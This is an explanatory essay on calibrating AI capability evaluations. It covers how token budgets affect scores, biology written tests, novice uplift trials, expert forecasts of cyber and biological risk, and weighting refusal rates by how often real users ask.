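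Counting for longer similarly lets a chemist detect a weaker radioactive source. With Currie's background of 20 counts a minute, known precisely, a ten-minute count will reliably detect a source that adds about 4.9 counts a minute, and a 40-minute count will detect one that adds about 2.4. The chemist can calculate this improvement in advance because radioactive decay follows a known law, but AI testers have to run the test with a larger budget to find out how much it helps.

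A longer count makes the estimate of the source's strength more certain without changing its average, whereas a larger token budget raises the average score. Running more tasks is therefore closer to counting for longer, and raising the budget is more like leaving a rock in acid until more of its metal has dissolved.

UK AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", a rule for deciding when to stop testing by checking whether extra computing still increases the number of tasks a model can solve. But if results level off, it may mean only that one way of using the computing has stopped helping. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same large budget among ten separate attempts and counted a success if any attempt reached the pass mark, the success rate rose from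 50% to 78%.

That increase matters more for safety when the user can recognise the best of ten answers. An attacker can usually see which exploit worked, but someone following medical or biological advice often can't tell which answer was right.

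## Biology tests and the help a model gives to people

A correct answer to a biology question makes someone more capable only if they recognise that it is correct and can act on it. Anthropic's lower biology threshold concerns help to a person with a basic technical background, so a company that relies on written tests has to estimate the model's effect on people from its score. Researchers call this effect uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with their other resources.

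Researchers measure uplift in trials. They give some participants a model as well as the internet, give the others only the internet, and compare the results. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a simple ratio:

uplift = performance with the model / performance without it.

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite whether one participant in a hundred succeeds with it or all of them do. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability, so in that case the measurement detects a capability but doesn't show how large it is.

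### What the written tests ask

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its makers developed its 322 questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The questions cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The similar Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with microbes that infect people. On both tests, the test-taker must pick every true statement from a list, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. Blind guessing succeeds about one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten.

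AI models overtook the experts in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 recent models. The model it introduces, Beam, tied for third place on the VCT with 52%, while experts average about 21%. On the HPCT, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, compared with 31% for experts.

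Every current model in the comparison scores better than experts on the HPCT, so that threshold doesn't distinguish between them. The scores themselves do little more to separate the leaders, because the top five were within one percentage point of each other. Even on a test with 322 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of 2.7 points.

### Trials on paper and in the laboratory

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight written and computer-based biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts.

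The largest laboratory trial gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants finished the three core tasks.

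Four of the 77 people with models managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, two more in the first group would have moved the uplift ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. People with models also got further through the work, and their completion rates were higher at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

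Studies of written plans and protocols fall between these two kinds of trial. Anthropic has run several for its system cards, and Vaccaro and colleagues collected the results. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a UK AISI study in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus.

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Effect of the model | 95% interval |
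|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Finishing three laboratory tasks | Ratio 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled | The same 153 | A typical laboratory task | Ratio 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Correct answers on tests | Odds ratio 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| UK AISI | Non-experts | A feasible written protocol | Odds ratio 4.7 | – |
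| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Number not given | Score for a weapons acquisition plan | Ratio 2.5 | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Number not given | Score on a virus reconstruction task | Ratio 1.97 | – |
| OpenAI, an earlier model | 100 people | Research tasks | Ratio 1.15 | – |

The table reports effects in more than one unit. An odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to an uplift ratio of 3.6 if 5% of people succeed without a model, but only 1.6 if 50% do. The highest possible uplift ratio also depends on the comparison group's success rate. In the laboratory trial, 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, so even a perfect model could not have produced a ratio above 1.8 on that task, and the actual ratio was 1.25.

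### Why high scores did not produce laboratory success

Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests make the models look better than they are because experts wrote the questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But the people who used the models more did not clearly do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

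Zhang and colleagues also found that people often failed to get the most out of a model. On a molecular biology test, novices using models scored 25%, about half the 49% that a model scored alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The novices' score was 132% of the model's, but it may be inflated because some participants had found the questions posted online. The ratio differs too much between the two tests for a single correction factor to convert a model's score into the score of a person using it.

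Another common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show physical technique. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many people in biosecurity assume, because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge, but more than half the participants without a model managed it.

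The models also often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, a team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found this when they reviewed the trial's transcripts (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Hong and colleagues had seen the same problem in the DNA assembly task, where people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. This explanation matters most for prediction, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Newer models could therefore help novices much more if bad advice was what held them back, but better advice would change less if the obstacle was poor manual skill.

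How much a model appears to help also depends on what the comparison group has. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, all the participants received the key scientific paper, and those with models did no better than those without (53% against 58%). The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for that test, so the result is not very reliable. But it makes sense that a model adds little when people already have the information it would have found for them.

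### One point from the laboratory

To convert scores into uplift, a company would need a calibration curve with test scores on one axis and uplift on the other. Each trial supplies one point. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting such a curve by regression:

uplift = β₀ + β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …

A company could then estimate a new model's uplift from its test scores and run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is worrying.

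For hands-on laboratory work, the curve has only one substantial point, which comes from the trial by Hong and colleagues. They describe the earlier studies as short or as pilots with at most ten people. Unlike a chemist's standards, their point is uncertain on both axes. Its position on the score axis is unclear because participants could switch among models from three companies, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial.

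Written work has more data points, but they don't belong on one curve because trials by different organisations have used different participants, tasks and ways of scoring. Of the nine earlier trials that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four reported no uplift figure and only one has public data.

Anthropic's trials come closest to a curve, because the company ran several models on the same task. In one planning trial, the ratio was 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4. On the virus task, it was 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Uplift therefore seems to rise with capability, which is enough to rank the models. But in the planning trial, only the figure for Opus 4 was statistically significant. Three points also can't test a regression on two benchmarks, because a regression with three coefficients will generally fit any three points exactly.

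Sonnet 3.7 also shows how much the result depends on the trial. An earlier planning trial, reported in the model's system card, gave it a ratio of 2.1, so the same model has scored 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32. Laboratories similarly got different readings from the same coronavirus sample, and shared reference material removed most of that disagreement. For comparable results, uplift trials would need shared tasks, scoring and comparison groups as well as a shared model.

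Suppose a company tried to use the laboratory result anyway. It assumes that the models in the trial would have averaged 45% on some written test, that a model scoring zero gives no uplift, and that the relationship is a straight line. A new model scores 60%. The pooled estimate of 1.42 then becomes

1 + 0.42 × 60/45 = 1.56,

and the interval runs from 0.65 to 3.2. The new model might hold novices back or triple their success, even if all three assumptions are right.

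The straight line is the least plausible of the three, because making something in a laboratory takes a series of steps, and a person can get stuck on one even if a model helps a lot with most of the others. In this invented example, a novice has to complete three stages.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | All three | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3% | – |
| Older model | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% | 1.5 |
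| Newer model | 90% | 60% | 50% | 27% | 9 |

The older model helps with a stage that most novices could already manage, and the newer one also removes the bottleneck at stage 2. If the stages count equally in a written test, the newer model's gain might look like steady progress. A curve fitted to older models would not predict the jump, because none of them had helped with stage 2.

Novices are also becoming more used to working with models, and companies are building tools that search databases or automate laboratory work. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

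### Asking experts to draw the curve

Because there are so few trials, some researchers ask experts to estimate the relationship instead. The most detailed attempts concern cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) described a criminal group that tries to create malware and succeeds 25% of the time without AI. They then showed cybersecurity experts five hacking challenges of increasing difficulty. For each challenge, they asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed if they had a model that could solve that challenge but none harder. The experts gave estimates, discussed them with one another, and revised them.

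Overall, they put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest challenges. But the two discussion groups disagreed. For the second challenge, which the fastest human team had solved in 42 minutes, one group's final estimates were 35% to 45%, or 10 to 20 percentage points above the baseline. The other group's were 27% to 28%, or 2 to 3 points above it.

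Both groups had the same evidence. The first group thought the model would help many criminals greatly because they lack technical skill. The second thought that results on isolated puzzles reveal little about messy real attacks. Murray and colleagues recognise that more puzzles would not settle this disagreement. They recommend uplift trials, which would measure how much a model helps people, something the experts had to guess.

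Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded two people's answers because of a misunderstanding. Discussion also brought the estimates within each group closer together, so they amount to little more than two independent opinions. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with each challenge because the challenges came in order of difficulty.

Murray's organisation, SaferAI, has since extended the approach to whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) presents expert judgement as a substitute for a direct mapping from capability to risk, which would be better if anyone had one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to nine scenarios and estimates the expected damage per year roughly as

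attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In seven of the nine, the models of the time increased the estimated damage. The formula multiplies four numbers, so their errors multiply too. If each number could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16, or about four if the errors are independent. The report advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

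The project also used language models as simulated experts, which cost much less than people. The simulated experts agreed fairly well with human experts on probabilities but predicted less uplift in quantities such as the number of attacks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites other work in which simulated experts gave higher ratings than people did, so there is no obvious correction.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the results of a laboratory trial in biology. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for their predictions before the results were known. The superforecasters in the table are people with a record of accurate predictions.

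| | Success with internet only | Success with models too |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected models to more than double the success rate. The virologists were the least accurate on both success rates, although there were only 17 of them. This is a good reason to distrust uncalibrated expert estimates of uplift, including those from people who know the subject best.

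Parry and colleagues then moved from uplift to harm. They asked for estimates of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage, given different possible results from a future trial.

| Novices with models who succeed | 5% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of outbreak risk | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

A tenfold increase in laboratory success thus raised the median forecast only about fourfold. Individual forecasts varied widely. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The forecasts moved much closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's answers, but their agreement isn't evidence that they are right.

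An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked about capabilities directly. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. That is a fivefold increase, while a fivefold uplift in an actual laboratory raised the later forecast only a little over twofold. The surveys had different participants and conditions, so the comparison is rough. Still, it would be odd for experts to find test scores more alarming than success in the laboratory.

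### Weighting failures by how often people ask

In January 2026, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, proposed bringing test results closer to real use with data on what people ask. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% mainly report a pass-or-fail rate. For tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, they suggest

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind.

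They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, with the shares taken from a collection of real conversations.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Harmful queries answered per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column follows the formula. The paper's printed values, about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, don't follow from its inputs and reverse the order of the two categories. With either set of values, similar-looking refusal rates correspond to differences of several hundredfold in how often the model answers.

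This is a useful correction for common harms, but it would be risky for biological weapons. Suppose one query in ten million is a serious request for help with such weapons, and a model refuses 99% of them. The calibrated frequency is one in a billion, which looks negligible beside the figures in the table, but a service that handles a billion queries a day would still answer one such request daily. Yu and colleagues also want benchmarks to account for severity, and the risk from rare catastrophes depends almost entirely on it. Frequency also doesn't measure uplift, since an answer may not help the person who asked.

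### Trials cannot keep up with models

Written tests are still needed, partly because a company can run one within hours of training a model. The laboratory trial took about 23,000 hours of participants' time, and Hong and colleagues published it six months after it ended, when newer models were already in use. Researchers also can't ethically ask people to make a weapon, so even the best trial uses a safe stand-in.

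Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking stand-ins by comparing uplift on pairs of similar tasks. One of their proposed standards, a correlation of at least 0.25, is very lenient, because a correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation. The check also can't cover the most dangerous tasks, so evaluators have to assume that a relationship found among safe tasks holds for those too.

The size a trial needs depends on how much uplift would be worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold as an example. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, a trial with the error rates Currie used (5% false alarms and 5% misses) needs about 44 people in each group to detect a fivefold uplift and about 440 to detect a doubling. The laboratory trial had about 76 in each group, so it was big enough to rule out a fivefold effect for novices using mid-2025 models, but it could easily have missed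 a doubling. A trial with 440 in each group, on the same schedule, would take about 137,000 hours.

Companies will therefore keep using proxies, and an uncalibrated one can mislead in both directions. People who took the 2025 scores as a measure of laboratory help would have overestimated what novices could do. But if they now dismiss such scores because of the trial, they may underestimate newer models, or the help that models give to trained scientists, whom the trial did not study.

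Better proxies would need less calibration. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that published papers tend to leave out. The test is closer to laboratory work than a list of statements is, but it still doesn't involve novices.

The most informative next step for calibration would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models, keeping the same tasks, scoring and comparison group. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If the true figure were 25%, a trial of the original size would almost certainly show it.
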